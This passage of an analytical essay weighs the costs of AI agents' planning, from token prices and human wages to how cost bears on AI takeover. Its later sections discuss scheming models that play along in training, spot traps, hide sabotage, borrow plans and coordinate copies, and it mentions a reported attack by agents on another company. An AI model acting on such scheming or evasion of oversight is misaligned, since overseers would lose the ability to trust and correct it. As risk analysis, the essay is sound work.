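| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of the plateau | $13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks | $350 |
| Software engineer | cheapest point | $120 |

GPT-5 can be much cheaper than a person on one task and more expensive on a somewhat longer one. An attempt at a 45-minute task cost about $10 and an attempt at a two-hour task about $240, so the budget had to grow about 25-fold to make the horizon less than three times as long. Since half of these attempts fail, a 45-minute success costs about $20, compared with $90 for the engineer. A two-hour success costs at least $480, twice the engineer's price, before anybody checks the work.

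Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending more, and agents will be able to do long tasks some time before they are affordable for that work.

The evidence is thin. The chart covers only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimated from an older model, so their true costs could be several times lower. Ord also compared cost with horizon length, not with release date. Two of his figures point the other way, since GPT-5 came out after o3 and handled two-hour tasks at about a third of o3's hourly cost for 90-minute ones.

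In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, the research organisation Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first. But it objects that all the models Ord compared were among the best available when they came out, so his analysis couldn't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months.

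Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. But according to the reply, small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so the price of reliable work may fall more slowly.

I think Ord's worry about prices applies to buyers who need today's hardest plans, while the falling prices that Epoch AI describes benefit buyers whose problems were already solvable last year.

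### The same job done both ways

An hourly wage is only a rough guide to what work is worth, because buyers pay for the importance of a task as well as its length. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, records an estimated market price for each task as well as the time it takes a person. The benchmark uses a real price where one exists and otherwise averages three experts' estimates.

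OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, compares models with professionals on work from many occupations. OpenAI reported that leading models finished the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the professionals. These figures cover only the model's running time and token charges, not the time people would spend checking the work, correcting it and fitting it into the rest of a job.

There is also little data to track such comparisons over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiles benchmark scores for 782 models, but only eleven have scores on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index, another test of economically valuable work.

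Quality is still a problem for newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Cheap work below the required standard is useful only if somebody can repair it for less than it would cost to start again.

An example shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose a software repair takes a programmer two hours at $60 an hour, a colleague at the same rate spends 15 minutes checking it, and four repairs in five are acceptable. An acceptable repair then costs an average of ($120 + $15) / 0.8, or about $169.

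An agent attempts the same repair in 100 steps. At each step, it adds 2,000 tokens to its context and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and output. The assumed prices are $5 per million new input tokens, 50 cents per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens, three to four times GPT-5's prices in the earlier example. New input then costs $1, cached input about $5 and output $3, for a total of about $9.

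Counting only tokens, the agent is about 19 times cheaper. But someone also has to spend 10 minutes writing instructions, which costs $10, and 20 minutes checking the result, which costs $20. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job at the average cost of $169. The table shows the cost of trying the agent once under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Average cost of a working repair |
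|---|---|
| Programmer only | $169 |
| Agent first, succeeding half the time | $123 |
| Same, with free tokens | $114 |
| Same, but checking takes an hour | $163 |
| Same as the second row, but succeeding a quarter of the time | $166 |

The agent saves about 27% rather than 95%. Free tokens would save only another $9, while slow checking or a low success rate would remove nearly all the savings. If the agent succeeded less than about 23% of the time, trying it first would cost more than going straight to the programmer. The example probably overstates the agent's savings, because the repairs it fails are likely to be harder than average for the programmer too.

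A buyer could avoid much of this uncertainty by paying only for successful work. But Smith reports that Jiaxin Pei, who helped measure agents' token use, thinks the main obstacle to such pricing is that agents can't predict their own costs. A provider that quotes a fixed price has to cover the occasional very expensive run.

### How fast prices are falling

Published estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from less than twofold to 900-fold, largely because they measure different things.

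| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | price per token of models that reach a set benchmark score | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman | cheapest cost per question of reaching a set score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a whole benchmark at a set score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times |

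The first row comes from Epoch AI, which analyzed six benchmarks over three years. It found that the token price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI calls this evidence less than ideal because it doesn't account for reasoning models, which can write far more tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics between April 2024 and November 2025.

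On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, the central estimate was also about a 5-fold fall in cost. But that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The evidence is therefore weakest for the benchmark closest to an agent's work, which is the most relevant one for planning.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers. Hardware becomes only about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance. If algorithms stopped improving, prices would fall considerably more slowly.

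The most recent large estimate, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) extends this rate to the past five years and puts it at four times the rate at which DNA sequencing became cheaper. However, *The price of AI is crashing* (Tom's Hardware) points out that the trend before 2023 is extrapolated.

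Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from this work in which the cost fell much faster than average. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

The pace also seems to slow. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the same research, the fall started at 66% a quarter and was 32% two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. On some benchmarks, costs stayed the same for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Anyone who assumes a steady 13-fold fall could therefore be badly wrong about a particular task.

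Zhu's much lower figure measures something different. Zhu estimates how price rises with capability across the market, then calculates how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. Suppose last year's model costs $10 per million tokens, and a much better one arrives this year at the same price. The same $10 now buys more capability, even though no model has become cheaper.

By this method, prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year, so nearly all of the decline came from better models entering the market. The index did not clearly fall during the last seven months. The result depends on how the study measures capability, and alternative methods give central estimates of about 29% to 59% a year.

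The gap remains even when only the cheapest capable models are counted. Zhu finds that the lowest token price fell about 37% a year among models above the January 2025 median and about 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile. A more likely explanation is that newer models need fewer tokens for the same result, which the price per token doesn't measure. In the FrontierMath example, token use fell more than eightfold while the price of each token nearly tripled.

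Zhu also tried to measure how the price of a completed task has changed, but the November 2026 version of the study withdraws an earlier result because the data can't show whether the price fell or rose. All the token counts come from the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether a model used more or fewer tokens before then. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's research, which is too few to test the 13-fold figure.

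### Why the bill can rise while tokens get cheaper

If the price of tokens falls tenfold but a better result takes 100 times as many, the bill rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks, which rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Part of the increase comes from larger models and longer reasoning. On the science questions, about half the improvement over time among the most cost-effective models coincided with higher spending. The link was weaker for mathematics and software, so better results don't always require spending more.

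Harder tasks also take more steps, and the amount an agent rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At METR's original doubling time of 205 days, the tasks agents can do become about 3.4 times as long each year. If the number of steps grows at the same rate, the amount of reading grows almost twelvefold a year. The table combines this growth with three possible falls in token prices, assuming that reading makes up nearly all the cost.

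| Yearly fall in token price | Change in the cost of an attempt | Change in Ord's hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | rises 1.2 times | falls by about two-thirds |
| 5 times | rises 2.4 times | falls by about a third |
| 1.7 times | rises 7 times | doubles |

In all three cases, an attempt at the longest feasible task gets more expensive. Whether its cost also rises relative to a person's depends on how fast token prices fall. An agent that regularly summarises its context would avoid most of the extra reading, and its hourly cost would fall in every row, though it might lose information it needs.

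Even a large fall in price may not extend the useful range of an agent very far, because failures increase with task length. With Ord's constant failure rate, the cost of a success on a task that takes a person *T* hours is

(*c* × *T* + cost of a check) × 2^(*T* / *h*)

where *c* is the hourly cost and *h* is the agent's half-life. Suppose *c* is $5, *h* is two hours, each check costs $20, and a person charges $120 an hour. The agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about eight hours. Cutting its hourly cost to 50 cents raises that limit to about 11.5 hours, while doubling its half-life raises it to about 17 hours.

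These figures are rough, but they suggest that for long plans, making agents more reliable would help more than making them cheaper.

### Faster work and parallel copies

An agent can save time by working faster and by working alongside copies of itself. Price data provide little information about either. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider's price for each model, and cheap services are often slower, so a fall in that price doesn't mean that fast service has become equally cheap.

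Individual agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations, so they may not match what users experience.

Running copies of an agent helps most when a job divides into independent parts. If a company has 100 such tasks that each take 40 minutes, 100 copies could attempt them all in 40 minutes, while one agent would need 67 hours. The token bill would be about the same. Hiring 100 people for 40 minutes would be hard at any wage, because someone would have to find and brief them first.

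If each of the 100 tasks needs the result of the one before, the work takes 67 hours no matter how many copies run. A chain is also more likely to fail. If Astra's score is its chance of finishing each task, it would complete about 73 of the 100 independent tasks, but without retries it would finish a chain of ten only about 4% of the time.

Most projects contain both kinds of work. With *n* copies,

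elapsed time = time for the chain + time for the divisible work / *n*

Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, and ten of those hours are a chain of steps that must be done in order. Ten copies of the agent would finish it in 19 hours, and 100 copies in 10.9. Adding another 900 copies would save less than an hour, while doubling the speed of the 100 copies would save about 5.5 hours, because it would also halve the time for the chain.

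Planning also includes some work that can be done in parallel and some that can't. Copies of an agent can investigate 50 suppliers at once, or each explore a different opening move. But they can't work out the best reply to an offer before the other side has made it, and neither more copies nor faster ones will shorten a six-week delivery. In a search several moves deep, they also have to work out each position before they can consider what follows.

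Dividing a task among copies of an agent creates extra work. If 50 copies each need the same 100,000 tokens of background, they read five million tokens before starting the task, which costs $25 at $5 per million, or $2.50 if every copy can use the cache. One agent or person then has to combine 50 reports, and may find that several copies have made incompatible assumptions. A manager dividing work among people has the same problem, though people take longer to brief.

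The supply of chips limits how many copies of an agent can run, but that limit is rising quickly. Epoch AI's list of publications gives 4.6-fold growth in a year for computing capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. Epoch AI argues that the data centres now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Whether that many agents would be useful depends partly on how much of the available work can be divided among them.

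## What the cost of planning changes in arguments about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems make the most important decisions about the future, in pursuit of goals that people would not endorse. Arguments that this could happen usually involve AI systems that plan. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, starts from the premise that it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best people at work that brings power. This premise is about the cost of building such systems. The cost of each plan they make is a separate question, and it matters much more to some arguments about takeover than to others.

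### From expensive plans to lower early risk

The informal argument that costly planning makes early AI agents less dangerous has five steps:

1. The first agents able to endanger humanity will be only just capable of it.
2. They will be worse at planning than at most other things.
3. Good plans will therefore be unusually expensive for them.
4. So they will plan less.
5. An agent that plans less is less likely to take over.

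One objection to the first step is that a much stronger system wouldn't have this weakness. It could run separate plans in many countries at once, since most of them wouldn't interfere with each other, and give up one plan where that helped another. A reply to this objection is that weaker systems come first, so they will make the first attempts, and perhaps even the first successful one.

Both points can be true, in which case the weakness delays a takeover. Suppose a takeover requires an agent that can handle tasks eight times as long as the first dangerous agent can. At METR's original doubling time of 205 days, agents would reach that length in about 20 months, or in a year if time horizons doubled every four months.

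The second step holds better for some parts of planning than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many formal planning problems as the best classical planners, so writing a plan is no longer an obvious weakness. There is stronger evidence that models make poor use of their own lookahead and lose track of instructions during long tasks. The third step follows if a low success rate means more attempts and more checks for each plan that works.

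The mistake in the fourth step is to confuse the average cost of planning with what an agent would pay for one important plan. An agent that weighs costs against benefits would skip a $500 plan for a job worth $100 but buy the same plan if $10 million depended on it. An agent could therefore plan very little in its ordinary work and still plan heavily for a takeover.

However, a supervised agent may be unable to use that much computing power without somebody noticing, even if it is willing to pay. Spending more also doesn't help with a problem that the agent fails on every attempt, and nobody can rehearse a takeover under real conditions. Poor reliability is therefore a better reason than high prices to expect early agents to fail.

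The last step is also doubtful. An agent that doesn't look far ahead may not foresee that people will catch it, and may try something that a better planner would avoid. The attempt would probably fail but could still do harm. Long tasks add another problem, because the agent's summaries could drop its rules but keep its goal.

### When an attempt would be worth making

Even a good plan doesn't give an agent a reason to carry it out. Carlsmith (2024) sets out what would, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He assumes that the agent roughly compares expected values. In simplified form, it attempts a takeover if

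*p* × value of success + (1 − *p*) × value of failure − cost of planning > value of the best alternative

where *p* is the chance of success. Carlsmith also counts the agent's reluctance to do what the plan requires, such as lying or hurting people.

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed attempt at 0, and continued cooperation at 60. With a 95% chance of success, an attempt is worth 95 points before subtracting anything for the effort of planning, so the agent would try, but with a 50% chance it is worth only 50, so the agent wouldn't. Subtracting one or two points for planning changes neither decision. The resources that planning requires matter here mainly when the agent has too few of them to do the planning that would raise its chance of success.

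Many classic arguments assume that takeover is very easy for the AI. Carlsmith recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is given the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. This makes sense only if taking over requires almost no effort or risk. When failure is a real possibility, the AI's other options matter much more. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett points out that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, yet violent takeovers are much rarer than one would expect from conflicting goals alone.

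The framework also assumes that the agent estimates its chance of success fairly well, which a poor planner may not do. Models already underestimate how many tokens their own tasks will use. An agent that overestimated its chance of success might attempt a takeover when cooperating would serve it better.

### The extra reasoning that scheming requires

A model could also start planning for power during training. Carlsmith (2023) examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs*, where "scheming" means performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He estimates about a 25% chance that training with standard methods on varied, long tasks would produce a scheming model, if the model were somewhat better than people, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation.

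Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives a much lower estimate than Carlsmith's for a similar idea. The two aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's applies only to models that already have coherent goals.

A scheming model has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It has to work out that performing well now will help it later, and check whether the time has come to stop cooperating. It may also work against its developers before then, and so have to plan how to avoid discovery. Carlsmith discusses these requirements as "speed costs". Training adjusts a model towards whatever earns more reward, so it may select against a model that uses computation for anything besides the task. *Deception I ain't got time for that* considers strengthening this pressure by making training favour programs that use less computation.

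People who are most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little extra planning. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of people who follow the Bible. Jesus already wants what God wants, Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible asks and do it, and Blaise Pascal obeys only because he fears hell. Pascal has to think more than the others to behave the same way, but Hubinger describes the difference as "at least a couple of extra steps".

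Hubinger also thinks the deceptive model has an advantage in simplicity. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training, so its parameters don't need to contain a precise description of what its developers want. It can work that out from its general knowledge when it needs to.

Carlsmith makes a rough comparison between the computation needed to decide to play along and the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and work on the task can't start until they are complete, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters.

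The first number is a thousand times larger, but it measures computation while the second measures parameters, and nobody knows how the two trade off in training. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy because a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work or store the conclusion. Training may also be too imprecise for either difference to matter. For example, the developers' choice of when to stop training could have a larger effect.

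*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that pressures towards speed and simplicity together favour honest models, though its author and Hubinger disagree about the role of speed in practice. One of Hubinger's reasons for pessimism, Carlsmith reports, is that the smallest models able to fit their training data tend to perform worst. If so, pushing hard for less computation may produce a less capable model, which developers would be reluctant to accept.

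A willingness to do extra reasoning for the sake of future power helps a scheming model less during training than it would help an agent already deployed. However much the model might value future power, training rewards only its current performance. If the extra reasoning lowers that performance, training can change the model long before the reasoning brings any benefit. Even reasoning that would add a trivial amount to a bill could therefore matter, if training is sensitive enough to detect its effect on performance.

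### Noticing a strategy and carrying it through

The ten steps in Carlsmith's calculation cover only the decision to play along. An agent may notice that a strategy exists in one short line of reasoning, but carrying it out could take months of checking and concealment.

A sceptic in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* objects that the model would need internal machinery to work out the deceptive strategy repeatedly. It could avoid this by storing the conclusion "perform well in training" as a kind of habit. But Carlsmith points out that training might then preserve the habit and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that behaves well without any plan for later.

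Checking for an opportunity is harder to reduce to a habit, because circumstances keep changing. Carlsmith compares the model to someone considering a crime in a heavily monitored state, where the police control much of the available information and constantly try to trick people into breaking the law. If its mistakes are independent, a model that recognises 99% of traps would get past 100 of them only 37% of the time. Each check may use almost no tokens, but the model has to be extremely reliable.

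Timing is also difficult for the model. If it spends too much effort looking for opportunities, it may do worse at its tasks, and training may correct this. The longer it waits, the more time people have to improve their safeguards, possibly with the model's help. Carlsmith also expects that catching a model in a real attempt would greatly help research and advocacy on the problem.

Working against the developers in the meantime is even harder. A spy in the Manhattan Project could pretend to share the project's aims by behaving exactly like a loyal employee. To sabotage the project, the spy would have had to behave differently and hide it. Similarly, a murderer has to invent an alibi and keep its details consistent, while an innocent suspect only has to remember where they were.

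Carlsmith finds it plausible that noticing the strategy is easy. He is less convinced that checking for opportunities is easy, and least convinced about sabotage, at least for models only somewhat better than people. However, deception often succeeds among people, and its difficulty depends on the opponent. An adult playing a bluffing game with children, for example, doesn't need to think very hard.

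Developers can make long-term scheming harder. Carlsmith suggests limiting a model's time and computation, setting more convincing traps, and making it plan in text that people can read. A model that planned without writing would leave no such text, but so far models can plan only a few steps this way, so a long scheme would probably need notes or repeated reasoning. Such restrictions can also make a model less useful for legitimate work.

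Carlsmith mentions another possible disadvantage of scheming, though he gives it little weight. Suppose two equally able people stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a large payment at the end. The enthusiast may do better, because he has tastes and rules of thumb suited to the work. Similarly, a scheming model might do worse than one whose habits serve the task directly, although people who work only for money often perform very well.

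### Borrowing plans from other models

An agent that plans badly may be able to get plans from a language model. Larks (2024), in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, argued that language models were becoming good at planning and forecasting before anyone had built capable agents with goals of their own. Once built, such agents could consult these models, so there might never be a period in which agents had goals but couldn't plan well enough to achieve them. Larks called this a planning overhang, comparing it to computing hardware that accumulates before there is software that can make full use of it.

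Larks wrote when the leading models were not particularly agentic, but agents built on language models now work for hours. The argument still applies to a weaker agent that can call a stronger model or a classical planner. Such a call would rarely be too expensive, especially for an important plan.

An agent that borrows a plan still has to carry it out. The small agent in Crafter collected diamonds only when it had a person's plans, which supports Larks's argument, but an agent can make mistakes even when following a correct plan. Over months, the agent would also have to notice when the plan was failing and describe the new situation to the model it consulted. If that model's provider monitors requests, asking for help could expose the agent's intentions.

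Larks considered the surprising conclusion that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning models, so that agents with goals would arrive while the available planning help was still weak. One commenter objected that an organisation can't start a dangerous line of research and expect everyone else to stop when it stops. Another would prohibit agents that maximise goals, and would instead build useful systems by putting language models inside ordinary software.

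Anyone trying to prevent a takeover can use the same planning models. The overhang therefore helps an agent most when it has better access to them than its opponents do, or when its opponents are slow to act on good advice.

### Whether there would be a lasting goal to plan for

All these arguments depend on the agent wanting something from a takeover. In *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, the writer Violet Hour doubts that training will produce such agents by default, but accepts that future systems will pursue goals flexibly. For example, a trained rat that starts further from a lever will walk further to press it, so it makes sense to describe the rat as trying to reach the lever. But an AI system could adapt its behavior like this on every task without having the same goal on all of them.

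Violet Hour uses "consequentialist planning" more narrowly. The system must have preferences about outcomes beyond its current training episode, which is roughly one task or period of activity that training rewards. It must also keep those preferences from one episode to the next and choose its actions because it expects them to satisfy those preferences.

An assistant that has to get its user to a meeting on time next Thursday may plan several days ahead and deal with obstacles on the way. In another episode, it may work on a scientific question. Each task has a goal, but that doesn't imply that the assistant pursues a single outcome across both. Violet Hour argues that popular stories of scheming, and of AI systems that take over to maximise their reward, depend on the extra assumption that it does, which is rarely defended.

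If this is right, an agent could plan extremely well with few resources and still not try to take over, because it would have no important plan to spend them on. Conversely, even if planning took many resources, that would give little protection from an agent that had a lasting goal and enough resources. A person could also give an agent a harmful goal on purpose, so the argument is less reassuring about misuse.

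Others expect commercial pressure to bring agents closer to the dangerous kind. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that AI development will by default produce agents that can plan, act on their plans and stick to them, because people want help with jobs such as growing a company over five years. He is less sure that these agents will have long-term goals, since many useful tasks end too soon for gaining power to help. Violet Hour replies to such arguments that useful work requires an agent to have goals within each task, but not goals that last from one task to the next.

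A commenter on Violet Hour's essay suggested that a single instance might be enough for a takeover. If unusual text in its context gave it a harmful goal, it could arrange for copies of itself to receive the same text, and the goal would last as long as the copies kept passing the text on. This wouldn't require a fixed goal in the model's parameters, but the instance would have to carry out a difficult plan before anybody stopped it.

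In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith also points out that a language model might be able to produce an effective plan and still choose its actions in some other way. The models that wrote about later moves in four-in-a-row but mostly chose based on the first one may be an example. An agent must also stick to its plan, and Carlsmith compares failing to do so to resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going.

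*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors into those that consistently go in the same direction and those that vary from one attempt to the next. Longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions made the errors more inconsistent, and more capable models were not reliably more consistent. The paper concludes that advanced systems are likely to fail in ways that don't look like the pursuit of a stable goal.

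Inconsistent errors would make a months-long secret plan less likely to succeed, though they can still cause serious accidents. Evidence of such errors concerns how models fail, so it can't rule out a stable goal behind their successes. Voting can also sometimes remove inconsistent errors, so an agent with a lasting goal might be able to become somewhat more consistent, at least on steps where it could compare several answers before acting.

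### One agent and many

The dispute began with a comparison to chess programs, in which an AI system follows a thousand plans at once. Copies of an agent could write a thousand plans for little money and in little more time than one plan takes, but they might interfere with each other when carrying out the plans.

Suppose each takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. But suppose each attempt also has a 10% chance of exposing the whole effort and ending it. If the agents make one attempt after another, their chance of succeeding before they are exposed is about 9%, however many attempts they plan. Better plans that raised the chance of success to 2% and cut the chance of exposure to 5% would increase this to about 29%.

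Even these figures overstate how well the large group would do, because copies of one model may all overlook the same safeguard. Using different models would reduce this problem, but their goals may differ, and each has to predict whether the others will keep an agreement. An agent planning alone doesn't need that coordination.

According to METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on another company's systems in July 2026. So agents can evidently keep working together, but the incident doesn't show how many resources their planning required.

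A group of agents can also threaten human control without a shared plan. Carlsmith distinguishes a single AI system powerful enough to take over alone from a world in which people depend on many AI systems to keep each other in check. He thinks the first may be avoidable, partly because earlier, weaker systems could help improve security and monitor their successors. But in the second, the checks would fail if the systems joined forces against people, or if each independently stopped following instructions. Independent refusals would require much less planning than a conspiracy, so the difficulty of coordinating offers little protection against them.

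Weak planning would also limit how much early agents could help with this defensive work. But people can plan the work, divide it into short tasks for agents and check the results. A scheming agent, however, has to manage its own long-term plan while hiding it from the people who check its work. This difference should favour the defenders as long as agents are better at short tasks than at long ones.
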